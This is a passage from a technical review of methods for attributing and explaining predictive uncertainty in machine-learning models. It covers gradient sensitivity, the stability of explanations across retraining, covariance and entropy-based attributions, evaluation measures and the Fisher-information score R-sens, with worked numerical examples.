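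Squaring has the same effect, because the average squared slope is the squared mean slope plus the slope's variance. In the running example, with x1 standard normal, the DGSM of x2 is 1 for the mean prediction and 2 when the squared slope is averaged over θ as well.

One remedy is to average the sampled slopes with their signs at each input before taking absolute values or squares and averaging over inputs. Belakaria and colleagues do this by using the mean gradient of the Gaussian process in their scores. However, the mean function is smoother than the functions it averages. In the one-observation case at x = 1, the squared mean slope is 0.37, while the average squared slope of the functions that fit the observation is 1. If the model is correct, the average squared slope is the better estimate of the true squared slope. The squared mean slope is safer for screening because uncertainty about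 a predictor's effect does not raise its score. Both are easy to report, and their difference is the variance of the slope.

### Do retrained models agree?

If gradients change when someone retrains the same model, a single gradient map partly reflects chance. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. They varied the starting weights, the order of the data and which units were randomly dropped during training, either one at a time or all together. They kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best in the pool. For pairs of these networks that predicted the same class for the same input, they measured the share of top-ranked features the two had in common.

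On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced this overlap the most, and varying everything at once usually reduced it about as much. Changing only the data order or the dropped units left the explanations more alike. Plain gradients and integrated gradients showed a similar pattern, so the more elaborate method did not remove the problem.

The differences between the sources of randomness were smaller on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement may be more likely with so many pixels. This explanation seems doubtful, because two random rankings share on average a tenth of their top 10%, however many features there are. The image networks also had a different architecture, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the data type from that of the model type.

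Conclusions about a group of features or a whole dataset can be more stable across retraining than conclusions about a single location or pixel. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied gradient attribution to neural networks that plan vehicle routes, training four copies of each variant with different seeds. Two copies agreed on the most important location only about half the time. For some variants, they agreed on the most important family of features in 95% to 99% of comparisons, though for others this fell to about 63%. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) likewise found that correlations computed from attribution maps across a whole dataset stayed stable between seeds, even though individual maps can vary.

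Retraining many times takes a lot of computation, so some researchers instead use the prediction's uncertainty as a warning that an explanation may be unreliable. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding explanations where epistemic uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) tests how well this uncertainty identifies explanations that change when noise is added to the input. For integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on plant images, it reports a perfect negative rank correlation between uncertainty and stability. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the correlation compares averages at seven noise levels, and any two quantities would give the same result if one rose steadily with noise and the other fell steadily.

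Their comparison of individual cases is more convincing, although it used SHAP on random forests instead of gradients. Withholding the most uncertain half of the explanations raised the share of stable ones from about 81% to 99.6% on bean data, but only from about 64% to 73.5% on wine data. Even where this works, the test measures stability under input noise, not under retraining. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so it would pass perfectly even if its coefficients were very uncertain.

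### Do the intervals cover the truth?

Models can agree and still be wrong, because they can share an error. Intervals with 95% coverage contain the true value in 95% of repeated data sets, but recent work often judges intervals in other ways. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) compares methods by the width of their 90% intervals and treats the narrowest as best, though a narrow interval can still miss the true value. Those intervals also describe uncertainty about the coefficients of a simple surrogate fitted around one prediction of a fixed model, not about what would change with more training data. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) compares its intervals with the variation under bootstrap retraining, which is closer to the right test.

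The theoretical guarantees concern global scores. Liu (2019), in *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, studies the average squared slope and shows that its uncorrected interval "will never cover the truth" for an irrelevant predictor, whose true score is zero. For example, if a single coefficient has the distribution N(0, s²), its central 95% interval runs from −1.96s to 1.96s and includes zero. The corresponding interval for its square runs from about 0.001s² to 5.02s² and excludes zero, because a square is never negative.

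Liu subtracts an estimate of this bias and proves that the corrected intervals reach their stated coverage as the data grow. *Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees* (2022) proves a similar result for a type of Gaussian process. In Liu's simulations with 200 predictors, five of which mattered, selecting variables by the corrected intervals scored 0.92 at 500 cases, where 1 is a perfect selection, compared with 0.70 for a test based on random forests.

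Liu's theorem assumes that the network can represent the true function and that the noise distribution is known. It is also least informative for irrelevant predictors, because the variance of the limiting normal distribution depends on the true slope. When that slope is zero everywhere, the variance is zero, so the normal approximation alone does not establish the coverage.

With finite data, coverage depends heavily on the model's assumptions. *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (2024) warns that a wrong prior mean or covariance function can make a Gaussian process's intervals for function values unreliable. Intervals for slopes can be even less reliable. In the one-observation case, suppose the analyst assumes a length scale (the distance over which values stay related) of 1 when the true one is 0.5. At x = 1, nominal 95% intervals then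 cover the function's value about 84% of the time and its slope only about 58% of the time.

Cui and colleagues prove that the uncertainty estimate for their interaction score can be made as accurate as desired by improving the uncertainty estimates for the predictions. That supports checking prediction intervals on held-out data, but a moderate error in the predictions' coverage can accompany a much larger error in the slope's, as the coverage of 84% for the predictions and 58% for the slope shows.

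## Which predictors make a prediction uncertain?

An analyst can find which predictors make a prediction uncertain by differentiating its spread, instead of its mean, with respect to each predictor. A predictor can affect only the epistemic part of the spread or only the aleatoric part.

### Differentiating the two parts

Depeweg and colleagues use a Bayesian neural network with an extra random input, z, which represents unmeasured influences. The network can combine z with the predictors, so the noise can vary with the input. For each test input, they draw 200 sets of weights and 200 values of z per set, which requires 40,000 runs of the network. The epistemic and aleatoric standard deviations (SDs) are the square roots of the two terms in the law of total variance, so both are in the units of the outcome. Depeweg and colleagues then differentiate each SD with respect to every predictor,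 take absolute values and average over the test inputs. Each score is therefore an expected absolute derivative (EAD), calculated for an SD instead of the prediction.

In the running example, the epistemic SD is |x2|, the aleatoric SD is 1 and the total SD is √(1 + x2²). None of them depends on x1.

| Quantity at (1, 1) | Value | Slope in x1 | Slope in x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic SD | 1 | 0 | 1 |
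| Aleatoric SD | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total SD | 1.41 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Total variance | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The slopes of the two SDs add up to 1, but the slope of the total SD is only 0.71. This is because the total variance is the sum of the two variances, so the slope of the total SD weights each part's slope by that part's SD divided by the total SD. If the noise variance were 100 instead of 1, the epistemic SD would still have a slope of 1 in x2, but the total SD would have a slope of only 0.10. A predictor can therefore rank high for its effect on epistemic uncertainty but hardly affect the width of the forecast.

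Depeweg and colleagues tested the method on 500 points from

y = 7·sin(x1) + 3·|cos(x2/2)|·ε,

where ε is standard normal noise. The method gave x1 the high epistemic sensitivity and x2 the high aleatoric one. The aleatoric result follows from the formula, since only x2 changes the size of the noise. The epistemic result also depends on where the data lie. The values of x1 came from a shifted exponential distribution that puts only about nine of the 500 points above 4, so the network has little information there. A signed average would have missed the effect of x2, because the noise level is symmetric around x2 = 0.

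On real data, epistemic sensitivities dominated for the Boston housing dataset, which has 506 cases, while aleatoric sensitivities dominated for a protein dataset with 45,730 cases, as expected if epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. For predictions of a power plant's electricity output, temperature and ambient pressure had the highest aleatoric sensitivities. Depeweg and colleagues advise looking for unmeasured variables that interact with such predictors, and monitoring predictors with high epistemic sensitivity so that their values stay where the model is confident. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the size of the network. Depeweg and colleagues note that underfitting produces high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, and overfitting the reverse.

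Depeweg and colleagues' most striking case is a dataset on the decay of a ship's gas turbine. The temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor each have the same value in every row. Both had little effect on the network's prediction but a high epistemic sensitivity. The researchers' explanation is that these predictors never varied in the training data, so any change in them would make the prediction very uncertain.

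The explanation is plausible, but a derivative is a poor way to detect the problem. For a set of sampled networks, the slope of the epistemic SD s is

∂s/∂xi = Corr(f, ∂f/∂xi) · SD(∂f/∂xi),

with the correlation and SD taken over the samples. The epistemic sensitivity can therefore never exceed the uncertainty of the slope itself, and it falls to zero if predictions and slopes are uncorrelated. This is what one would expect at the constant value, where the model is most certain. Suppose, for example, that x2 had always been 0 in the data and that the epistemic SD were √(1 + x2²). It would rise from 1 at x2 = 0 to 3.2 at x2 = 3, but its slope at 0 would be zero. With 200 sampled networks, chance alone produces a correlation of about 0.06 on average, which gives a clearly positive score if the slope is uncertain enough. Part of the reported sensitivity may therefore be sampling noise. Running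 the model with the temperature changed by a realistic amount would be a safer check.

Aleatoric uncertainty alone can be explained more simply, using a network that also predicts its own noise variance. *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) applies ordinary explanation methods to that variance. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) does this with integrated gradients for a network that corrects gyroscope readings. The y-axis gyroscope received the largest attribution for both the predicted correction and its uncertainty. In practice, then, the mean and the noise need not depend on separate predictors the way they do in the toy test.

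### Uncertainty maps for classifiers

A classifier outputs class probabilities, and its uncertainty is usually measured by their entropy, −Σ pi·log pi. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) points out that standard gradient methods adapt easily to entropy. With several sampled networks, the entropy of the averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty, the average of the networks' entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. For example, if one network gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the total is 0.69, the aleatoric part is 0.33 and the epistemic part is 0.37.

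For a single network with two classes, a saliency map made from plain gradients of the entropy would be blank for the most uncertain input possible. Let S be the difference between the class scores and p the probability of the first class. The derivative of the entropy with respect to S is −S·p(1 − p). At S = 0, the classes are equally likely and the entropy is at its maximum, but the derivative is zero.

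*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) also reports that gradients of uncertainty tend to vanish and produce scattered maps. Its method, UA-Backprop, passes the uncertainty backwards in three steps and divides it up at each step.

1. It divides the uncertainty among the classes. Entropy is a sum with one term per class, so each class receives its own term. In the two-network example, each class receives half of the epistemic part, 0.18.
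2. Within each network, it divides each class's amount among the class scores, using the gradients of the softmax. A normalisation makes the fractions positive and makes them add up to 1. With the setting used for colour images, a class with probability 0.1 passes 96% of its amount to its own score, and a class with probability 0.9 passes 59%.
3. It spreads each score's amount over the pixels in proportion to a gradient map of that score, then averages over the networks.

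Every step divides up a fixed amount, so the pixel values add up to the uncertainty. This completeness is weaker than that of integrated gradients, where it follows from calculus, because the normalisation imposes it even if the gradient maps are wrong. The pixel values are also never negative, so the map cannot show that part of an image makes the prediction more certain. Wang, Joshi and colleagues intend this because they want to locate imperfections in the input.

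The maps were tested by blurring up to 2% or 5% of the pixels in the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty in four datasets, starting with the highest-ranked pixels, and recording the largest fall in uncertainty. UA-Backprop reduced uncertainty by 61% on average, compared with 58% for a blur-based version of integrated gradients, 56% for ordinary integrated gradients and 54% for plain gradients. The blur-based version did better than UA-Backprop on two of the datasets, and UA-Backprop's small lead over plain gradients suggests that this test does not distinguish well between the methods.

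In a second test, where the source of the added uncertainty was known, Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced a square of 10 by 10 pixels with the square at the same position in another training image. They kept the 200 altered images whose uncertainty had risen most and looked for the square with the highest average attribution in each. Its overlap with the replaced square was above one half in 26% of cases for UA-Backprop, 11% for plain gradients and 8% for integrated gradients. UA-Backprop's lead over plain gradients is much clearer in this test, but it still missed about three quarters of the replaced squares.

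UA-Backprop is also fast because it needs only one backward pass. It took 0.34 seconds for an image of a handwritten digit, while the blur-based method took 3.39 seconds. Wang, Joshi and colleagues used the maps to direct a network's attention during training on small samples, which raised average accuracy from 48.8% to 51.4%. Maps from all the other methods raised accuracy too, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points, so the gain is only partly due to UA-Backprop.

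### Dividing an ensemble's variance

For an ensemble of regression models, the division can follow from the definition of variance. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, measure uncertainty by the variance of the members' predictions. Suppose that an attribution method divides each member's prediction y into shares e1, …, ed that add up to y. The variance of a sum is the sum of all covariances between its terms, so

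Var(y) = Σi Σj Cov(ei, ej),

where the variance and covariances are over the members. The analyst explains each member separately with an ordinary method and computes the covariance matrix of the explanations. A diagonal entry measures how much the members disagree about one predictor's contribution. An entry off the diagonal shows whether their disagreements about two predictors reinforce each other or cancel.

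If each member is linear, y = w1·x1 + w2·x2, then the share of predictor i is wi·xi, and the matrix entry for i and j is Cov(wi, wj)·xi·xj. If the two weights are uncorrelated across members, with variances 4 and 1, then at the input (1, 3) the diagonal entries are 4·1² = 4 and 1·3² = 9, and the off-diagonal entries are zero. The total variance is therefore 13, of which 4 comes from x1 and 9 from x2.

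The derivative ranks the two predictors in the opposite order, with x1 first. The variance is 4·x1² + x2², so its gradient is (8·x1, 2·x2), which equals (8, 6) at this input.

| At x = (1, 3), where the variance is 13 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance attribution | 4 | 9 |
| Gradient of the variance | 8 | 6 |
| Fall in variance if the predictor drops by 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Fall in variance if the predictor drops to 0 | 4 | 9 |
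| Fall in variance if someone learns the weight exactly | 4 | 9 |

The gradient shows which small changes to the inputs would make a prediction more certain. The attribution is the right guide for planning data collection, because it shows which weights most need to be estimated better. In this example, differences among the members' weights for x2 account for most of the variance, so an analyst who used the gradient to plan data collection would start with the wrong predictor.

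Each ranking also depends on how the analyst codes the predictors. The gradient changes with their units, and the attribution, like gradient times input, changes with the location of zero. If the analyst replaces x2 with x2 − 3, the predictor's value becomes 0, it receives no share, and the 9 moves to the model's intercept. The gradient is still (8, 6).

Bley and colleagues call their method second-order because the matrix is related to the Hessian. If the members are piecewise linear and the shares come from gradient times input, each entry is xi·xj times half the corresponding second derivative of the variance. In the example, the second derivatives are 8 and 2, which again give 4 and 9. The method works for ReLU networks, even though their own second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, because the variance is quadratic in their outputs.

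Correlated weights make the matrix harder to summarise. Suppose the two weights have a covariance of −1.5, which can happen when x1 and x2 are similar in the data and the members agree on their joint effect but not on how to divide it. Each off-diagonal entry is then −4.5, and the total variance falls from 13 to 4. Bley and colleagues offer two ways to get one number per predictor. The first keeps only the diagonal, giving 4 and 9, which no longer add up to the total variance. The second adds each predictor's covariances to its diagonal entry, giving −0.5 and 4.5, which add up to the total, but the negative share is hard to interpret. It seems better to report the full matrix when the covariances are large.

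*Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) uses the same covariance matrix to measure how uncertain an explanation is, the subject of the previous section. If the shares add up to the prediction, the matrix can be used to study the uncertainty of both the explanation and the prediction. When the members disagree about how much x2 contributes, the explanation for x2 is uncertain, and that disagreement is also part of the uncertainty in the prediction.

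Bley and colleagues applied the method to German electricity prices, using an ensemble of ten networks. During a storm in February 2020, the largest interactions around midnight were between high renewable production and low demand. These interactions, which separate scores for each predictor would not have shown, led them to suspect that the difference between demand and renewable production drives the uncertainty. Over the whole month, uncertainty was higher when this difference was low.

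They also trained networks to classify faces as male or female, using no pictures of people with glasses. On test images with glasses, the method attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses. Further training on pictures of people with glasses reduced that share and raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2%. The test images were the 100 whose uncertainty fell most after the further training, so they show the method under favourable conditions.

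### Uncertainty compared with the average case

Covariance attributions compare the present input with zero. To explain why a prediction is more uncertain than most, *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) adapts SHAP by replacing the prediction with its entropy. This method needs no derivatives. The predictors' shares add up to the difference between the entropy at the present input and the average entropy over the population, according to *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026).

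In the running example, the entropy is a constant plus half the logarithm of 1 + x2², so x1 always receives zero. If the predictors are independent standard normal variables, x2 receives +0.08 at (1, 1) and +0.88 at (1, 3). It receives −0.27 wherever x2 = 0, because predictions there are more certain than average. The covariance method would assign zero to x2 at these points, since a variance on the diagonal cannot be negative.

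Koenen and colleagues extend the method to models that predict several outcomes at once, such as the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m. A predictor might change how strongly the two temperatures are correlated without changing the uncertainty at either hour. Its attribution would then be zero if computed separately for each hour, and also under the method of Bley and colleagues if the analyst added up the variances of the outcomes. Koenen and colleagues therefore also attribute the joint entropy, which falls as the correlation becomes stronger.

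### Testing uncertainty attributions

Nobody knows the correct uncertainty attribution for a trained network, so researchers rely on indirect tests. The most common is feature flipping, which removes predictors and measures the fall in uncertainty rather than in a class score. Bley and colleagues applied it to seven regression datasets, using ensembles of ten networks and the 100 most uncertain test cases in each dataset. They replaced each removed value with a random one that was plausible given the remaining predictors. The score is the area under the curve of remaining uncertainty, and lower is better.

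Their best version scored 0.269 on average, where lower is better. It used the diagonal of the covariance matrix and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Applying LRP directly to the variance scored 0.288, integrated gradients 0.333 and the plain derivative 0.482. The derivative came last on all seven datasets. It also came last when dropout, which randomly switches off units of a single network, replaced the ensemble.

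The test removes whole values, whereas a derivative describes small changes, so this result does not discredit the derivative. In the linear example, removing x2 first cuts the variance from 13 to 4, while removing x1 first cuts it only to 9, so the gradient, which ranks x1 first, must do worse on this test. A test that changed each predictor slightly would favour the gradient. Among the methods that aim to divide up the variance, using covariances gave a fairly small advantage.

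Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, tested whether measures of attribution quality agree. They defined eight measures of five properties: whether attributions reflect the model, repeat when recomputed, change smoothly with the input, concentrate on few predictors, and respond when uncertainty increases. They computed all the attributions with the diagonal version of Bley and colleagues' method, combined with several ways of explaining each network. The data were wine ratings with 11 predictors and images of handwritten digits. For each dataset, they trained networks on five splits and evaluated 100 test cases per split.

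The table shows five of the measures for the wine data with dropout. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to randomly altered copies of the input.

| Measure | Better | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between repeated runs | higher | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Feature flipping | lower | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
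| Change in attribution relative to change in input | lower | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Spread over predictors (entropy) | lower | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Rise in rank of an altered predictor | higher | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |

The last measure tests whether a predictor's attribution rises in the ranking when its value is set to four standard deviations above its mean. A rise from eighth to second place scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. The gradient methods usually ranked the altered predictor higher than before, while SHAP and LIME tended to rank it lower.

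Schiller and colleagues expected SHAP and LIME to do badly because both rely on random sampling. The covariance method treats all variation between explanations as disagreement between networks, so it also counts sampling noise. The entropies support this account. SHAP's entropy was 2.38, close to the maximum of 2.40 for 11 predictors, so it gave all predictors nearly equal scores. This is probably also why SHAP looks best on the smoothness measure, since nearly equal scores have little room to change. Anyone choosing a method by smoothness alone would have picked SHAP, although its ranking was practically random.

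The results for the digits were less encouraging. When Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of random patches, the altered pixels fell in the ranking for every method, with scores between −0.14 and −0.44. The researchers cannot tell whether the attributions or the measure is at fault. Feature flipping was also unreliable on the digits. On the wine data, different attribution methods tended to score well on the same test cases, with a correlation of 0.82, but on the digits the correlation was 0.04. Schiller and colleagues suspect that removing features can push an input outside the training data and so create new uncertainty.

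The two measures of whether attributions respond to increased uncertainty were almost uncorrelated. One is the rise in rank, and the other compares the attribution with a linear approximation of how dropout affects the explanation. Schiller and colleagues take this to mean that the measures capture different aspects of responsiveness to uncertainty, but it could equally mean that one of them does not measure it at all. Two datasets and one family of attribution methods are too few to tell which reading is right, but the result is good reason to distrust a method that has passed only one kind of test.

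### A test with medical experts

None of these measures shows whether an attribution helps its reader. Wang, Duell and colleagues tested this with a method for medical diagnosis that does not take derivatives of the uncertainty. A second network reconstructs the patient's data from the diagnostic network's internal summary. The method weights each feature's reconstruction error by the feature's importance for the prediction, which it computes with expected gradients. This weighted error is the feature's attribution, and the sum over all features is the uncertainty.

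On two cancer datasets and two sets of medical images, the chance that a wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty score than a correct one was between 79% and 93%. The attributions can point to a missing measurement. In one wrong prediction of lung cancer, "smoker: yes" accounted for 0.48 of a total uncertainty of 0.92, and an oncologist commented that the model needed to know how much the patient smoked.

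A method that weights features by importance would give little warning that a change in an unimportant feature could make the model uncertain. Wang, Duell and colleagues prove that a feature receives zero if the prediction does not depend on it, and they count this as a desirable property. But the constant air temperature in the ship data hardly affects the prediction, and according to Depeweg and colleagues any change in it would make the model very uncertain.

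Five medical experts each judged nine predictions about images of blood cells. Three were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts first saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score. They agreed with the wrong prediction in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong predictions. They then saw the attribution and reported whether it changed their confidence. Confidence tended to rise for the correct predictions and fall for the wrong ones with high uncertainty.

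The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where a warning would matter most. In four responses, experts became more confident in the wrong prediction and said that the attribution matched their own doubts about the image. An explanation of uncertainty can make a prediction more convincing because the explanation seems sensible. The study is weak evidence that the attributions improve decisions, because it had no comparison group and the experts reported their own changes in confidence.

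## How can the whole predictive distribution be differentiated?

Changing a predictor can alter a forecast's mean, its spread, or both. Differentiating the mean and spread separately gives two numbers per predictor but no rule for combining them. Paananen and colleagues provide a rule with R-sens, which measures how fast the whole predictive distribution changes as one predictor changes. This requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

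### The divergence between two predictions

For two distributions with densities p and q, the Rényi divergence of order α is

Dα(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln ∫ p(y)^α · q(y)^(1−α) dy,

where α is positive and not equal to 1. As α approaches 1, it approaches the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y)) dy.

This is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of p when the outcomes really come from p. Both divergences are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two normal distributions with means μ0 and μ1 and variances v0 and v1, van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the formula

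Dα = α(μ1 − μ0)²/(2·vα) + 1/(2(1 − α)) · ln(vα / (v0^(1−α) · v1^α)), with vα = (1 − α)·v0 + α·v1,

which holds as long as vα is positive.

In the running example, the predictions at (0, 1) and (0, 3) both have mean 0, but their variances are 2 and 10. The divergence from the narrow prediction to the wide one is 0.29 for order 1/2, 0.40 for KL and 0.51 for order 2. In the opposite direction, KL is 1.20, and the divergence of order 2 is infinite because vα is negative. Only order 1/2 gives the same value in both directions. The choice of order and direction therefore matters for inputs this far apart, but for neighbouring inputs the direction stops mattering and the order only changes the scale.

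### Why the second derivative is needed

The divergence between the predictions at a fixed input x and a second input x′ reaches its minimum, zero, at x′ = x. Its first derivative with respect to x′ is therefore zero at that point for every predictor, so it is useless as a sensitivity score. The second derivative there can distinguish between predictors because it measures how sharply the divergence rises as x′ moves away from x.

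To compute it, write the divergence as ln H/(α − 1), where

H(x′) = ∫ p(y | x)^α · p(y | x′)^(1−α) dy.

At x′ = x, H is 1. Let ∂i stand for differentiation with respect to predictor i of x′. At x′ = x,

∂i H = (1 − α) ∫ ∂i p dy = 0,

because the total probability is always 1. Differentiating again gives

∂i² H = (1 − α) ∫ [∂i² p − α(∂i p)²/p] dy = α(α − 1) ∫ (∂i p)²/p dy.

The term with ∂i² p disappears for the same reason as before. Dividing by α − 1 gives the second derivative of the divergence:

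∂i² Dα = α · E[(∂i ln p(y | x))²].

The expectation on the right is the Fisher information about xi. It is large when a small change in xi makes some outcomes much more likely and others much less likely.

A model usually returns the parameters λ of a distribution, such as a mean and a variance, and these depend on x. By the chain rule, the expectation is then (∂λ/∂xi)ᵀ · I(λ) · (∂λ/∂xi), where I(λ) is the Fisher information matrix of the parameters, with entries E[∂ln p/∂λk · ∂ln p/∂λl]. R-sens is the square root of the second derivative:

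R-sens(xi) = √( α · (∂λ/∂xi)ᵀ · I(λ) · (∂λ/∂xi) ).

The square root is appropriate because, for small steps, the divergence grows with the square of the step size. Its root therefore grows in proportion to the step size, as the change in an ordinary prediction does.

The order α multiplies every score by the same factor, √α, so it does not affect their ranking. Paananen and colleagues set α to 1. Some papers, such as *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences* (2020), define the divergence with the factor 1/(α(α − 1)) instead of 1/(α − 1), which removes α from the scores.

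The derivation assumes that one can differentiate inside the integral. Van Erven and Harremoës state the result for "sufficiently regular" models. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) notes that earlier work left the exact conditions open, and proves the result for orders above 1 under explicit conditions. These conditions are not necessary, because they exclude normal distributions whose variance changes, and the result holds there too. For two normals with equal means and variances v and v(1 + u), the divergence for small u is αu²/4, as the Fisher information predicts.

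The result fails for some distributions. Suppose the outcome is uniform between 0 and x. Raising x by h gives a KL divergence of ln(1 + h/x), which is proportional to h instead of h² for small h, so the second-derivative argument does not apply and the model has no finite R-sens.

### Normal predictions

For a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the Fisher information is 1/v for the mean and 1/(2v²) for the variance, with no term linking them. This gives

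R-sens(xi) = √( (∂m/∂xi)²/v + (∂v/∂xi)²/(2v²) ).

The formula adds a mean part and a spread part, then takes the root. In the running example, m = 2·x1 + x1·x2 and v = 1 + x2². The spread part is zero for x1 because v does not depend on x1.

| Point | Variance | Mean part, x1 | R-sens, x1 | Mean part, x2 | Spread part, x2 | R-sens, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4.5 | 2.12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
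| (0, 1) | 2 | 4.5 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| (1, 3) | 10 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Uncertainty affects the scores in two ways. In the mean part, greater uncertainty lowers the score for a given slope. From (1, 1) to (1, 3), the slope in x1 rises from 3 to 5, but the score for x1 falls from 2.12 to 1.58 because the standard deviation of the prediction more than doubles. The spread part gives a predictor a nonzero score even if it changes only the width of the forecast. At (0, 1), the slope of the mean in x2 is zero, but the score for x2 is 0.71.

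At any single input, the discount divides all the mean slopes by the same standard deviation, so only the spread part can change the order of the predictors. The discount affects a ranking only when the analyst averages over inputs, because steep slopes at uncertain inputs then count for less.

The scores also indicate how much evidence it would take to distinguish the original prediction from the one made after a small change in an input. For a small step h in xi, the KL divergence is about (h × R-sens)²/2. At (1, 1), raising x1 by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.0225, and raising x2 by 0.1 gives 0.0047. If outcomes were drawn independently from the original prediction, it would take about 130 of them on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the prediction with x1 raised, and about 640 to reach the same odds against the one with x2 raised.

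The spread part depends on the relative change in the variance. When x1 = 0, the score of x2 is √2·|x2|/(1 + x2²), which is 0.71 at x2 = 1, 0.42 at x2 = 3 and 0.14 at x2 = 10. Far from zero, the forecast is already very wide, so one more unit of x2 changes its width by only a small proportion. At x2 = 0, the score is zero because the variance is at its minimum. R-sens shares this weakness with the derivative of the standard deviation.

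R-sens does not depend on the units of the outcome. Switching from euros to cents, or even from y to ln y, changes no probabilities and so leaves the divergence unchanged. The units of the predictors still matter, as they do for every derivative.

### Should noise reduce a predictor's score?

Paananen and colleagues motivate R-sens as a way to account for epistemic uncertainty, but v in the formula is the total variance, which includes noise. If the noise variance in the running example were 9 instead of 1, and the posterior distribution for θ were the same, the scores at (1, 1) would fall from 2.12 to 0.95 for x1 and from 1.00 to 0.35 for x2.

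If the noise is constant and the model has no epistemic uncertainty, R-sens divides all scores by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Noise that varies between inputs can reverse the ranking. Suppose the model is known exactly, and the noise standard deviation is 1 for half of all cases and 10 for the other half. Predictor A has a slope of 1 in the low-noise half, predictor B has a slope of 3 in the high-noise half, and each has a slope of 0 elsewhere. The expected absolute derivative is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, but the average R-sens is 0.5 for A and 0.15 for B.

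R-sens gives the better ranking for someone who wants to know which predictor visibly changes a single outcome. But a planner interested in the average outcome of a large population should rank B first, because the effect of the slope remains when the noise averages out over many cases.

Leaving the noise out of the predictive distribution does not solve the problem, because noise also keeps the variance in the denominator away from zero. For the earlier Gaussian process with one noise-free observation at x = 0, R-sens is 1.12 at x = 1 but 14 at x = 0.1, where the function is known almost exactly. The variance there is so small that a small absolute change in it is a large relative change.

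The discount comes from the Fisher information and is not inevitable once the analyst considers the whole distribution. An alternative for normal predictions with standard deviation σ is

√( (∂m/∂xi)² + (∂σ/∂xi)² ).

*Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2021) compares the corresponding geometry with the Fisher version in generative models, which turn a few hidden variables into data such as images. In the running example, the alternative gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of 1.22 at (1, 1). At (1, 3), the scores are 5 and 1.38. The alternative counts changes in spread but does not scale down slopes where the spread is large.

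The alternative measures how far the distribution moves in the units of the outcome, while R-sens, the Fisher version, measures how easily one could tell the old distribution from the new one. *Free Entropy Minimizing Persuasion in a Predictor-Corrector Dynamic* (2023) summarises Chentsov's theorem as showing that the Fisher metric is the only one that stays the same when one replaces the data with a summary that loses no information about the parameters. The theorem is a good reason to use R-sens for questions about evidence, but a weaker one when the size of the change in euros or degrees matters.

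### Should a predictor with no slope count?

Linear regression shows most clearly what the spread part measures. Paananen and colleagues consider a Bayesian regression with normal noise of unknown variance and a flat prior. Because the noise variance is itself uncertain, the predictive distribution is a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. With location m, squared scale q and ν degrees of freedom,

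R-sens(xi) = √( [ (ν + 1)·(∂m/∂xi)² + ν·(∂q/∂xi)²/(2q) ] / [ (ν + 3)·q ] ).

As ν grows, this approaches the formula for normal predictions. With N observations, D predictors, data matrix X and estimated noise variance s², the regression has

ν = N − D and q = s²·(1 + x(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵀ).

The slope of m is the estimated coefficient, and the slope of q is 2s² times the matching entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵀ.

The published formula labels q as "Var", but q is the squared scale of the Student-t distribution, whose variance is q·ν/(ν − 2). With ν = 8, the variance is a third larger than q, so using it in place of q would make the mean part a quarter too small and leave the spread part unchanged.

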